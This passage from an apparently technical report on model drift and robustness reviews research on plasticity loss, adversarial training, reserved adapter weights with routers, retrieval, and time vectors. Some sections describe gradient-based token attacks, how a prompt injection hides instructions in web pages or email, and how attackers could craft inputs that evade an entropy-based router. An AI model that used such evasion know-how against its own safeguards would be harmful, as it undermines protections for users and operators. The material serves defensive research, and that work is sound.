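Long pretraining can also make a small model harder to fine-tune. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo 1B, saved at different points in its pretraining, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were better. Afterwards, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on a test of instruction-following than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. Overall, the 3-trillion-token copy did about as well as one with half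 its pretraining.

A model with 7 billion parameters, also trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, showed no such drop. That is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for the smaller model, so a drop might still appear with longer training.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models for different lengths of time and added the same amount of random noise to their weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning, which also changes the weights, had a similar effect. Fine-tuning at a lower learning rate reduced the damage but could also prevent the model from learning the new task well. These experiments also addressed a weakness in the OLMo comparison, where the saved copies differed in learning rate as well as in the amount of training text.

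A model can also become slower to learn new material, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for it in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly the copy's loss fell.

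At first, experience with other languages helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually, every model began to learn it less well. This started after the first cycle for the models with 5 and 12 million parameters, and after the seventh for the model with 83 million. A formula fitted to all the sizes gives the number of 5-billion-token blocks, T, before the decline starts in a model with P parameters:

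T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.827

For a model with 1 billion parameters, T is about 360, or 1.8 trillion tokens. For 7 billion parameters, the decline would start at about 9 trillion tokens. A model seven times as large can therefore train on only five times as much text before it begins to lose plasticity. If a developer increases the training text in proportion to the model's size, the larger model will begin to lose plasticity after a smaller fraction of its training.

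These predictions fit Springer and colleagues' results reasonably well, but the larger prediction is for a model 22 times the size of any in the experiment. The measured effect was also so small that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had to smooth their results to find where it began. The three smallest models lost plasticity even when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages weren't the only cause.

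Öncel and colleagues' updates provide evidence from models that developers use in practice. The table shows how much each model's accuracy changed on true-or-false questions about events after its original cutoff. The tokens per parameter are approximate and refer to the original pretraining.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 600 | +12.2 |
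| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,900 | +1.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2,000 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3,000 | +4.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4,200 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9,000 | −1.1 |

Size alone doesn't explain these results. The two largest models are nearly the same size, but one gained six times as much as the other. Apart from Llama 3.1 8B, the models with fewer tokens per parameter gained more. The plasticity formula doesn't account for the exception. By its estimate, Llama 3.1 8B had trained long enough to start losing plasticity, but so had Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo 2 1B, which each gained nearly 5 points. With only six models, which also differ in design and training data, the pattern could be due to chance.

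Zhao and Zhu found that training on records in date order reduced the number of update steps by a larger percentage in larger models. This suggests that shuffled training makes larger models relatively harder to update.

A team choosing an open model to update repeatedly should check how many tokens the model was trained on, as well as how many parameters it has. If two models are equally accurate, the one trained on fewer tokens per parameter is probably the safer choice. The team can test this by giving both models the same small update and comparing what each learns and forgets.

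### Attacks

Larger models are not reliably safer against adversarial inputs. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters, built on the Pythia and Qwen2.5 models. Their main attack adds ten tokens to the end of a message, using the model's gradients to search for tokens that change its answer. They counted an attack as successful if it made the model misclassify a message it had previously classified correctly.

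The effect of model size depended on the task. When models classified film reviews as positive or negative, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in spam detection, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when models judged which of two words was longer.

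In adversarial training, larger models needed fewer attacked messages than smaller models to become equally robust. However, each message took so much more computation that the larger models needed more computation overall. With the same amount of computation, adversarial training therefore made the smaller models more robust.

At every model size that Howe and colleagues studied, attacks succeeded more often when the attacker and defender both doubled their computation. The attacker's advantage shrank as the models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage with large enough models, but the experiments didn't reach that point. Attacks on larger models also took more computation, partly because the attacker had to run the model while searching for an attack. A spammer who tests messages by sending them to someone else's filter doesn't have to supply that computation.

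### Why robustness might need more parameters

There are theoretical reasons to expect a robust model to need more capacity. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that an ordinary classifier only has to put each training example on the correct side of a boundary, while a robust one also has to do this for every altered version of the example that an attacker is allowed to make. This can require a more complicated boundary.

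They expressed this as a training objective:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's alteration. The inner part finds the most damaging alteration to each example, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. In experiments on images of handwritten digits, a very small network could learn the task with ordinary training, but when trained this way it gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks could both learn the task and resist attack.

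Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound on the number of parameters. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n training examples, each described by d numbers, so closely that it even fits some of the random errors in their labels. Let L be the most that the model's output can change for each unit of change in its input. A small L means that an attacker has to alter the input a lot to change the answer. Under certain assumptions about the data and the model, and leaving out constants:

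L ≥ √(nd / p)

With 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, about 10,000 parameters can be enough to fit the data, but L is then at least √100 = 10. Reducing this lower bound to 1 takes a million parameters, 100 times as many.

The theorem shows that having enough parameters is necessary for a model to be robust in this sense, but not that it is sufficient, since ordinary training may never find suitable weights. This fits Howe and colleagues' finding that size alone gave no consistent protection.

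The theorem also measures an alteration by how much it changes the numbers that represent the input. This suits images, where an attacker can change every pixel slightly, better than text, where a scammer can replace every word of a message and keep its meaning. The reworded message may then be so far from the original that even a very smooth model can give a different answer. A formula based on a fixed set of examples also doesn't cover an attacker who watches the model and invents a new trick.

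### Spending the same amount on a newer small model

A larger model takes more computation to train, so a fair test has to give a smaller model the same amount. A common estimate of training computation is 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Training a model with 3 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10²¹ operations, while a model with 1 billion parameters takes 1.8 × 10²¹ for the same text. The difference is enough to retrain the smaller model fully twice, or to update it 100 times on 6 billion tokens each time, the amount that Öncel and colleagues used.

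The larger model also takes more computation to run. A model with N parameters uses about 2N operations to read or generate a token, so the model with 3 billion parameters uses three times as many as the smaller one. Over a trillion tokens, the difference is 4 × 10²¹ operations, which is more than the difference in training.

A team can compare the options by training four models:

| Model | Text after the original cutoff | Total computation |
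|---|---|---|
| Small, trained once | None | Low |
| Large, trained once | None | Full budget |
| Small, trained for longer | None | Full budget |
| Small, updated regularly | Each new period's text | Full budget |

All four models start with the same training cutoff, and the team tests them on the same later periods. Comparing the first two shows whether extra capacity raises overall accuracy or slows its decline. The third shows how much of the large model's gain the small one could have achieved with more training on old text, though very long training may make the small model harder to fine-tune. The fourth is the refresh baseline. The large model is worth its cost only if it beats this baseline over the whole time the team expects to use it.

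Lazaridou and colleagues came close to this test when they compared a small, current model with a larger, older one, but they didn't match the two models' computation or limit the small model to text from before each test month.

A team that chooses the larger model will still have to update it, and each update will cost more. In the earlier example, the cheapest retraining interval was 6.3 months. If tripling the model's size also triples the full cost of an update, that interval grows by a factor of √3, to about 11 months. With accuracy falling by half a point a month, the average loss between updates rises from 1.6 points to 2.7. The larger model therefore has to start more than a point higher to match the smaller one's average accuracy.

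## Reserving parameters for adversarial inputs

A developer who adds capacity to a model can let every input use it or reserve some of it for adversarial inputs. In the second case, ordinary and adversarial inputs share most of the model's weights, but each kind also has a small set of its own. This design aims to provide the protection of adversarial training without losing accuracy on ordinary text.

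### What adversarial training costs

Each step of adversarial training, which Madry and colleagues described as a min-max problem, searches for the most damaging change to an example and then adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. The search has to be approximate because a sentence of m words with n possible substitutes for each word has (n + 1)^m versions (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022, *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*). With 20 words and five substitutes for each, that is about 3.7 × 10¹⁵. Some methods search among real word substitutions, while others make small changes to the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Changing embeddings is faster because the algorithm can follow the gradient, but the result may not correspond to any real text.

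Developers often train on ordinary and altered inputs together:

loss = α × (loss on ordinary inputs) + (1 − α) × (loss on the worst alterations found)

Here α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the loss on ordinary inputs counts relative to the loss on attacks. A single set of weights may have to compromise between the two. Suppose a model has one weight w, its loss on ordinary text is (w − 1)², and its loss on attacks is (w − 3)². With α at one half, the best value is w = 2, which leaves a loss of 1 on each. Separate weights for ordinary text and attacks, set to 1 and 3, would bring both losses to zero. In a spam filter, the conflict might come from words that spammers can easily change. A filter that learns to ignore those words resists attack better but loses useful evidence about ordinary mail.

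The accuracy a real model loses depends on how its inputs are altered. Altinisik and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, to classify IMDB film reviews. They tested it on other IMDB reviews, on Yelp reviews, and against four attacks that replace words.

| Training | Accuracy on IMDB | Accuracy on Yelp | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 91.2% | 63.8% |
| With replaced words (three methods) | 92.6–92.7% | 89.2–90.0% | 49.2–59.5% |
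| With altered embeddings (PGD) | 93.8% | 92.1% | 66.2% |
| With back-translated reviews | 93.4% | 91.5% | 41.6% |

Training on replaced words gave some protection but lowered accuracy on IMDB by about one point. It took about 1,500 minutes or more, compared with 79 for ordinary fine-tuning. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that some replacements changed a review's meaning, so its label was no longer right. Training on altered embeddings raised accuracy on both kinds of review but gave no protection here.

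Back-translation, which translates a review into another language and back, protected best against adversarial inputs and barely lowered accuracy. On a second set of shorter reviews, it protected about as well as replacing words. These results are from an old model, but they show that a model with fully shared weights doesn't always have to give up accuracy for protection. Before reserving parameters, a team should check whether protection lowers its own model's accuracy.

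### Shared and reserved weights

Write ψ for the shared weights, φ_clean for the weights reserved for ordinary inputs and φ_adv for those reserved for adversarial ones. The joint loss becomes:

α × L(x; ψ, φ_clean) + (1 − α) × max over δ of L(x + δ; ψ, φ_adv)

L is the loss on an example x, and δ is the alteration. A training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of ordinary examples and search for damaging alterations to them, with the model using φ_adv.
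2. Run the ordinary examples through the model with φ_clean and the altered ones with φ_adv.
3. Add the two losses, weighted by α.
4. Update ψ using both losses, and update each reserved set using only its own.

In the one-weight example, ψ could be 2, φ_clean −1 and φ_adv +1, so the sums are 1 and 3. After training, the model runs in either a clean mode or an adversarial mode, depending on which reserved set it uses.

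### From normalisation layers to adapters

The idea comes from image models. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) found that training a medium-sized network only on attacked images lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 81.7% to 78.2%. They suspected that the drop came from how the network used batch normalisation. Each batch normalisation layer rescales the network's internal signals using their mean and variance over the current batch, then applies a learned scale and offset. If ordinary and attacked images have different statistics, a shared mean and variance fit neither kind well.

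Xie and colleagues used separate normalisation layers for attacked and ordinary images and shared all other parameters. In one large network, this raised accuracy on ordinary images from 84.5% with ordinary training to 85.2%. They wanted to improve recognition rather than protect against attacks, so they discarded the layers for attacked images before testing. The advantage of separate layers over adversarial training with shared layers shrank as networks grew, from 0.9 percentage points in the smallest network to 0.1 in a much larger one, although separate layers still helped the larger network on distorted images.

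Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, tested whether ordinary and attacked images need separate statistics. They let both kinds share the mean and variance but gave each its own learned scale and offset, and the network resisted attacks as well as one with fully separate layers. They then tried layer normalisation, which rescales each input by itself and uses no batch statistics. Resistance to attack still collapsed when both kinds shared a scale and offset and returned when each had its own, so the benefit came from the separate trained weights.

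This connected the method to adapters, small sets of weights that specialise a shared network for one kind of data. In an image Transformer with 86 million parameters, Rebuffi and colleagues reserved only one input token for each mode, which added 768 parameters.

| Training | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images only | 82.6% | 0% |
| Attacked images only | 76.9% | 56.2% |
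| Both, with all weights shared | 82.4% | 0% |
| Both, with reserved tokens: clean mode | 83.6% | 0.01% |
| Both, with reserved tokens: adversarial mode | 77.7% | 49.9% |

The reserved tokens made up less than 0.001% of the model, so the improvement can't have come from extra capacity. But the clean mode had almost no protection against attacks, and the adversarial mode resisted them less well than a model trained only on attacked images.

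Transformers for text normally use layer normalisation, so the argument about batch statistics doesn't apply to them. The argument for separate trained weights could still apply, but it needs its own evidence. Text models show little sign of consistently separating ordinary from adversarial inputs by themselves. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) examined attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that pass information between tokens. In one test of Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, the heads most important for ordinary text were in layers 7 to 14, and those most vulnerable to attack were in layers 0 and 1. The separation was incomplete on a second dataset and in every test of BERT and RoBERTa.

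### Early designs for text

*PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao et al., 2022) added a defence module to a BERT classifier and froze the original 109 million weights. The module has 9.9 million trainable weights, or 9.1% of the model's size. It places five artificial tokens before the input and adds 35 trained vectors to the attention layers. During adversarial training, a filter rejects alterations that would probably make the model worse on the original text.

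The table shows accuracy on two sets of film reviews, before and after an attack that replaces important words with near-synonyms.

| Training | Short reviews | Short, attacked | Long reviews | Long, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.5% | 4.9% | 94.2% | 12.2% |
| Adversarial training of all weights | 92.9% | 16.5% | 94.6% | 34.5% |
| PlugAT | 92.6% | 20.8% | 93.9% | 36.1% |

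PlugAT trained four to six times faster than the adversarial training in the middle row and protected slightly better against this attack. It did slightly worse against a different attack on the short reviews (41.8% versus 43.4%). All the models still failed on most of the reviews in the table after the attacker altered them.

A module trained on the short reviews also worked on a classifier for the long ones, which scored 34.0% under attack. A team could therefore reuse a module on a similar task. But PlugAT doesn't test the main claim for reserved parameters, because every input passes through the module. Ordinary adversarial training also didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered reviews in this experiment, so separate weights had no conflict to resolve.

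Nguyen and Le (2024), in *Adapters Mixup*, came closer to reserving parameters for adversarial inputs. They froze a pretrained model and separately trained one adapter on ordinary text and another on altered text. Training on the attacks therefore left the shared weights unchanged, unlike training with the joint loss. For each new input, the system blends the adapters' weights in proportions that depend on how certain its predictions are.

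These are their results for RoBERTa, averaged over five tasks and four attacks that replace words. The last column, calculated for this report, shows overall accuracy if 5% of inputs are adversarial.

| Training | Ordinary text | Altered text | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 91.7% | 49.7% | 89.6% |
| Altered text only | 55.7% | 69.8% | 56.4% |
| Both, in a single model | 89.8% | 65.6% | 88.6% |
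| Equal blend of the two adapters | 90.6% | 66.7% | 89.4% |
| Blend chosen for each input | 91.6% | 71.4% | 90.6% |

Joint training lowered accuracy by 1.9 points on ordinary text and raised it by 15.9 points on altered text, so it would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 11% of inputs were attacks. Choosing a blend for each input almost eliminated the loss on ordinary text. With BERT, the same method reached 83.2% on ordinary text and 66.4% on altered text, compared with 81.8% and 61.1% for joint training.

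These results support separate weights, but the single model trained on both kinds of text did not collapse as the image Transformer had. It kept most of the protection that training only on altered text provided. The case for separate weights is therefore weaker for text than for images, though the attacks differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Choosing a mode for each input

During training, the developer knows which inputs are adversarial. After release, inputs arrive unlabeled, so the system needs a router to choose a mode for each one.

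Suppose that 5% of the traffic is adversarial and the two modes have these accuracies:

| Mode | Ordinary text | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 50% |
| Adversarial | 70% | 68% |

Using the clean mode for everything gives an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 50 = 89.9%. Now add a router that sends 80% of attacks to the adversarial mode. Each attack it catches has an 18-point better chance of a correct answer, so overall accuracy rises by 0.05 × 0.80 × 18 = 0.72 points. But each ordinary message it misroutes has a 22-point worse chance. If the router misroutes a share m of ordinary messages, the cost is 0.95 × 22 × m = 20.9m points. The router helps only if:

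m < 0.72 / 20.9 ≈ 3.4%

| Ordinary messages misrouted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90.6% |
| 1% | 90.4% |
| 3.4% | 89.9% |
| 10% | 88.5% |

The limit is strict because ordinary messages outnumber attacks by 19 to 1. If only 1% of traffic were adversarial, the limit would fall to about 0.7%. Nguyen and Le's adversarial RoBERTa adapter is much worse on ordinary text. With the accuracies of their two adapters, and 5% of traffic adversarial as before, the limit would be 2.4%.

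Overall accuracy counts all errors equally, which may not suit the team. If an error on an attack does five times as much harm as an error on an ordinary message, the limit in the first example rises from 3.4% to about 17%. A team should set the router's threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does in its own deployment and a recent estimate of how common attacks are.

Nguyen and Le's router uses entropy, which measures how uncertain a prediction is:

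H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives each label. The clean adapter tends to be less certain about altered text, so higher entropy moves the blend towards the adversarial adapter. Suppose the clean adapter's entropy ranged from 0.05 to 0.65 on a sample of ordinary training texts and is 0.20 on a new message. Its share would then be (0.65 − 0.20) / (0.65 − 0.05) = 75%. The system calculates a second share from the adversarial adapter's entropy and averages the two.

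Nguyen and Le also tried to save computation by using the adversarial adapters only when the clean adapter's share fell below a threshold. In a test where 15% of inputs were attacks, this method missed a quarter of the attacks, and overall accuracy fell from 88.3% to 85.6%. The system used the adversarial adapters on up to about 30% of inputs. Since the attacks it caught made up only 11% of all inputs, as many as 22% of the ordinary texts may have triggered the adapters. A router that switched completely between the two adapters could tolerate misrouting only about 7% of ordinary texts when 15% of inputs are attacks. Blending reduces the harm from such mistakes because a misrouted text still gets some benefit from the clean adapter.

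Using the same blend for every input avoids routing. Rebuffi and colleagues blended their reserved tokens this way, which let them trade accuracy on ordinary images against protection. Averaging the two modes' predictions gave a better trade-off but took twice the computation. Nguyen and Le's equal blend scored one point lower on ordinary text and 4.7 points lower on altered text than the blend chosen for each input.

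### Protection against other kinds of attack

Reserved weights can protect only against what they learn in training. In Nguyen and Le's results with RoBERTa, protection weakens as the test attacks become less like those in training. The scores are average accuracy on texts with altered characters.

| Attacks used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Word replacements | 65.3% |
| A different character attack | 69.7% |
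| The same character attack | 76.6% |

Word replacement and character changes both edit existing text, but an attacker can also insert new text. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether training against one of these two families of attack protects against the other. They studied three kinds of model that score text. Retrievers find relevant passages, rerankers sort them, and reward models rate a chatbot's answers during its training.

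An edit attack on a reranker succeeded if it moved an irrelevant passage to the top of the ranking. An insertion succeeded if adding an unrelated sentence raised the score of a relevant passage. The results below are for a reranker built on Qwen3 0.6B. The middle column counts a failed attack as 512 steps, the maximum allowed.

| Training against | Edit attacks that succeeded | Average editing steps | Insertions that succeeded |
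|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 94.2% | 122 | 21.1% |
| Simple edits | 75.6% | 270 | 23.0% |
| Insertions | 96.2% | 112 | 0.2% |
| Both, with other methods | 80.8% | 273 | 0.3% |

Training against edits made the reranker harder to fool with edits but slightly easier to fool with insertions. Training against insertions almost eliminated successful insertions but gave no protection against edits. Protection did carry over in the reward model, where training against insertions raised the average number of editing steps from 98 to 163.

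Combined training gave the broadest protection, although each specialised method could still be best against the attack it targets. It also did little harm to ordinary performance. The average quality score rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for retrievers and from 61.5 to 62.4 for rerankers, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 for reward models. Tamber and colleagues did not reserve any weights, so combined training is a strong alternative to test first.

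A team that reserves weights could train one adapter on every known family of attack or a separate adapter for each. Separate adapters are easier to add when a new attack appears, but they make it harder to choose the right blend. When Nguyen and Le went from one known attack to three, an equal blend of the adapters fell from 90.6% to 76.4% accuracy on ordinary text. When the blend was chosen for each input, accuracy on ordinary text stayed at 91.6%, and accuracy on attacks unseen in training rose from 65.7% to 69.1%.

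### Recent successors

In a newer design, the developer decides where protection is needed, so the system doesn't have to judge each message. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this design to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model processes, such as a web page or email. They trained five new token embeddings, about 20,000 numbers in all, and left the rest of the model frozen. Half of the training examples contained injected instructions. A developer puts the five tokens before the input when an application handles untrusted text and leaves them out otherwise, in which case the model behaves exactly as before.

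The researchers tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On the largest benchmark, hand-written injections succeeded 0.24% of the time with the tokens, about as rarely as with defences that retrain the model. Defences that only add written warnings or reminders to the prompt let through more than 11%. Against a stronger attack that used the model's gradients, the tokens lowered the success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%.

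This approach suits applications where each input clearly comes from a trusted or an untrusted source. It is less useful for a spam filter, where every message comes from outside and most are legitimate. The tests used benchmarks, and there is no known test from 2025 or 2026 of reserved parameters in a deployed text system, so it is unclear how well the defence would work once real attackers had time to adapt.

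### What it can do for natural drift

Reserved parameters don't give a model new facts. If a company changes its name or a law changes the correct label, neither φ_clean nor φ_adv contains the new information until the team updates the model. Reserving parameters for different time periods is a separate idea, aimed more directly at drift.

Adversarial training can still help with some unfamiliar inputs. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests, training with altered embeddings raised accuracy on Yelp reviews by 0.9 points for a model trained on IMDB and by 1.1 points for one trained on another set of film reviews. Training with replaced words lowered it in both cases. Rebuffi and colleagues tested a blend of their clean and adversarial tokens on eight image datasets, including sketches and distorted photographs, where it averaged 61.2%, compared with 55.8% after ordinary training. These tests changed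 the kind of text or image rather than its date, so they don't show whether the method slows the decline in accuracy after a training cutoff.

Natural drift could also make the router worse. New slang and product names may make the clean adapter less certain, and a router based on entropy could then mistake ordinary messages for attacks. Suppose the router in the earlier example misroutes 1% of ordinary messages at release and 5% a year later. Even if each mode stayed as accurate as it was at release, overall accuracy would fall from 90.4% to 89.6%, below the 89.9% that the clean mode achieves alone. The team should label a sample of the messages its router flags and recheck the threshold as the traffic changes.

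Another risk is that updating the shared weights may weaken the protection, because the reserved weights were trained to work with a particular version of them. Freezing the shared weights avoids this but prevents them from learning from new text. After each update, the team should test both modes again and retrain φ_adv if necessary.

### The decisive controls

Besides the usual matching of data, computation and tuning, a fair test needs to separate the benefit of reserving weights from that of adding them. It also needs to separate the quality of the two modes from that of the router. Five models would do this:

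| Model | Trained on attacks | Extra weights | How the model uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh baseline | No | None | — |
| Joint training | Yes | None | — |
| Unreserved weights | Yes | Same number as below | On every input |
| Reserved weights, perfect routing | Yes | Two reserved sets | True labels choose the mode |
| Reserved weights, real router | Yes | Two reserved sets | The router chooses the mode |

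The most important comparison is between the third and fourth models. If they do equally well, the extra weights or the adversarial training explain the gain, and the team doesn't need to build a router. If the fourth model is better, the difference between it and the fifth shows how much accuracy the router loses. None of the text studies includes this full comparison. Nguyen and Le, for example, didn't compare their two-adapter blend with an unreserved adapter of the same total size.

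Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, provide evidence about the third model. They used adversarial training on adapters and LoRA weights that process every input. In one experiment, they trained a model on 1,000 examples to classify how pairs of words are related. Including character changes chosen to raise the loss during training increased accuracy on words with a missing letter from 60.7% to 65.1%. Accuracy on unaltered words stayed almost the same, at 89.6% compared with 89.8%. Small added weights can therefore gain some robustness without being reserved for adversarial inputs. But the experiments tested random errors rather than attacks, and did not compare these weights with reserved ones.

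The router also needs to be tested against attacks designed to evade it. An attacker who knows how it works can search for alterations that cause errors in the clean mode but that the router classifies as clean. A router based on entropy is vulnerable to any alteration that makes the clean mode give a wrong answer with high confidence. Nguyen and Le used six standard attacks, none designed to evade their entropy measure, so their results may overstate the protection.

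A similar weakness appears in mixture-of-experts models, which use a router to send inputs to different groups of weights. *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that these models become less robust when the router picks a weaker expert, and that making the second-choice expert robust improves stability. A team whose model has two modes could give the clean mode some adversarial training, so that the model keeps some robustness when the router misses an attack.

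Testers should attack the router and both modes together and measure the accuracy of the final answers. In the earlier example, a router that catches 80% of attacks and misroutes 2% of ordinary messages raises overall accuracy by 0.3 points. If attackers adapt and it catches only 20%, the same router lowers overall accuracy by 0.24 points, so the team would do better to use the clean mode for every message.

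## Retrieval, weight arithmetic and date-aware models

The remedies described so far all require training. Retrieval doesn't, and weight arithmetic reuses models the team has already trained. Date-aware models need training, but they are meant to stay accurate for longer.

### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for the passages closest to the question and puts them in the model's input before it answers. The model can then use facts that its weights don't contain. In the earlier example, a model with a cutoff in June 2024 kept naming Rishi Sunak as prime minister. With RAG, it can give the right name if the search finds an article from July, and the team can keep it current by adding articles to the collection.

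Retrieval helps when facts are outdated or names are new, but not when the definition of a label changes. If a newspaper becomes stricter about insults, retrieving articles about the people involved won't help a classifier apply the new limit. A chatbot could follow the new guidelines if they were included in its prompt, but a classifier fine-tuned under the old rule never learned to follow written instructions, so it needs examples labeled under the new rule.

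A poor search can also make answers worse. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy that changes from "30 days" to "60 days". Both versions are about equally similar to a question about the policy, so the search may return either one. On the time-dependent questions in *TEMPO* (2026), Llama 3 70B scored 77.3 out of 100 without search. Every search system tested lowered the score, by up to 3.5 points, while giving the model the right documents raised it to 80.5.

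Search models go out of date too. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) points out that most neural search models learn from a fixed collection of documents. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) give the example of a question about which countries were hit by hurricanes in 2020. A useful passage might mention only that "Iota" caused damage in Nicaragua, and a model that has never seen Iota used as a hurricane's name may not connect the passage to the question.

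Some systems save computation by searching only when the model's confidence is low. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this approach misses many outdated facts, because a model can assign high confidence to an answer that used to be right. Searching every time is safer for questions about facts that change often.

Adding dates to the search helps, but the system also has to work out how long each fact stayed true. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, built a set of questions about events from January 2024 to October 2025. Most existing methods struggled with it, including plain retrieval and several that update the weights. Their own system, Chronos, ranks each stored fact by:

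score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × e^(−Δ/h)

Here Δ is the time between the fact's date and the period in the question, h sets how quickly relevance fades, and α sets how much similarity counts. Take the question of who was the world's richest person on 20 August 2025. In the researchers' data, Elon Musk took first place on 8 June 2024 and Larry Ellison took it on 10 September 2025, so the answer is Musk. But Musk's entry is 438 days from the date in the question and Ellison's is 21. If h is 100 days, the time part of the score favours Ellison, with 0.81 to Musk's 0.01. Chronos addresses this problem by arranging the facts it finds on a timeline before the model answers, which works only if the search returns both entries.

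### Whether retrieval stops the decline

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) tested eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 31,510 questions. Language models wrote the questions from daily news published between January 2020 and December 2024. For each question, the model had to predict something an article later reported, such as which baseball player would go on the injured list before a certain game.

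Without retrieval, average accuracy on true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% to 50.7% over the five years, a relative drop of 21.55%. On multiple-choice questions it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%, a relative drop of 11.33%. Some models increasingly refused to answer, which counted as an error, but accuracy still declined when refusals were excluded.

They then gave the models five articles for each question, all from before the event. Recent articles helped several models, but accuracy still fell over time. The researchers show this decline only in charts and give no average, so the figures of 21.55% and 11.33% apply only to models without retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less accurate with the articles than without them, and so, at times, was Llama 3 8B when the newest available article was older than its training cutoff.

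Those articles predated the events, so they couldn't contain the answers. Asking a chatbot about yesterday's news is closer to the researchers' third test, in which the models received the article each question was based on. Accuracy in that test approached 90%, but it still declined over time for most models.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the models' internal representations had gone out of date, and that retrieval can't replace continued pretraining. Öncel and colleagues later showed on the same questions that continued pretraining can help. It is less certain that outdated representations made the models worse at reading later articles. No two of the eight models differed only in their cutoff, so the later articles or questions may have been harder. Lazaridou and colleagues had earlier found no difference between an older and a newer model when both could read the article.

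When a model with retrieval gives a wrong answer, a team can look for the cause by giving it the correct document by hand. If the model then answers correctly, the search caused the error. If the answer is still wrong, the team can give the same document to a version of the model with a later training cutoff. Only a better answer from that version would suggest that the model needs newer training text.

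### Adding and subtracting weights

Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, fine-tuned copies of T5, an older language model, on data from single years or months. They then subtracted the pretrained weights to get a "time vector":

v_t = θ_t − θ_pre

Here θ_pre is the pretrained weights and θ_t is the weights after fine-tuning on period t. Vectors from nearby periods pointed in similar directions, so the researchers tried averaging the first and last years' vectors to get a model for the years between. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's average scores on those middle years. The summary score measures overlap with reference summaries.

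| Fine-tuning | Politician's party (F1) | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 68.9 | 38.6 |
| Last year | 69.7 | 35.1 |
| Average of the two models | 77.7 | 38.9 |
| The test year itself | 83.4 | 42.4 |

Averaging the vectors for two years could help a team whose archive has a gap between them. But the averaged model draws on labels from both years, and the table doesn't compare it with a single model trained on both. When Nylund and colleagues averaged a small model's vectors for every year, the result scored 60.8 on the party task, compared with 78.5 for one model trained on all the years together.

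They also tried to move a classifier forward in time without new labels. The method takes a classifier trained on 2015 labels, adds what the model learned from unlabelled 2020 tweets and subtracts what it learned from unlabelled 2015 tweets:

v_2020 ≈ α₁v_2015 + (α₂u_2020 − α₃u_2015)

The u vectors come from the unlabelled tweets. The method improved scores on later years for the larger models, with bigger gains for more distant years. But the researchers tried 324 combinations of the three multipliers and reported the best one for each target year. A team would need labels from 2020 to make that choice, and could fine-tune on them instead. Changing α₁ alone, with no recent text, also improved many results, so part of the gain may have come from tuning on the test year.

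### Extrapolating to the next period

A more ambitious method uses no data from the target period at all. It assumes that the weights will keep moving as they did before:

θ_next = θ_t + α(θ_t − θ_previous)

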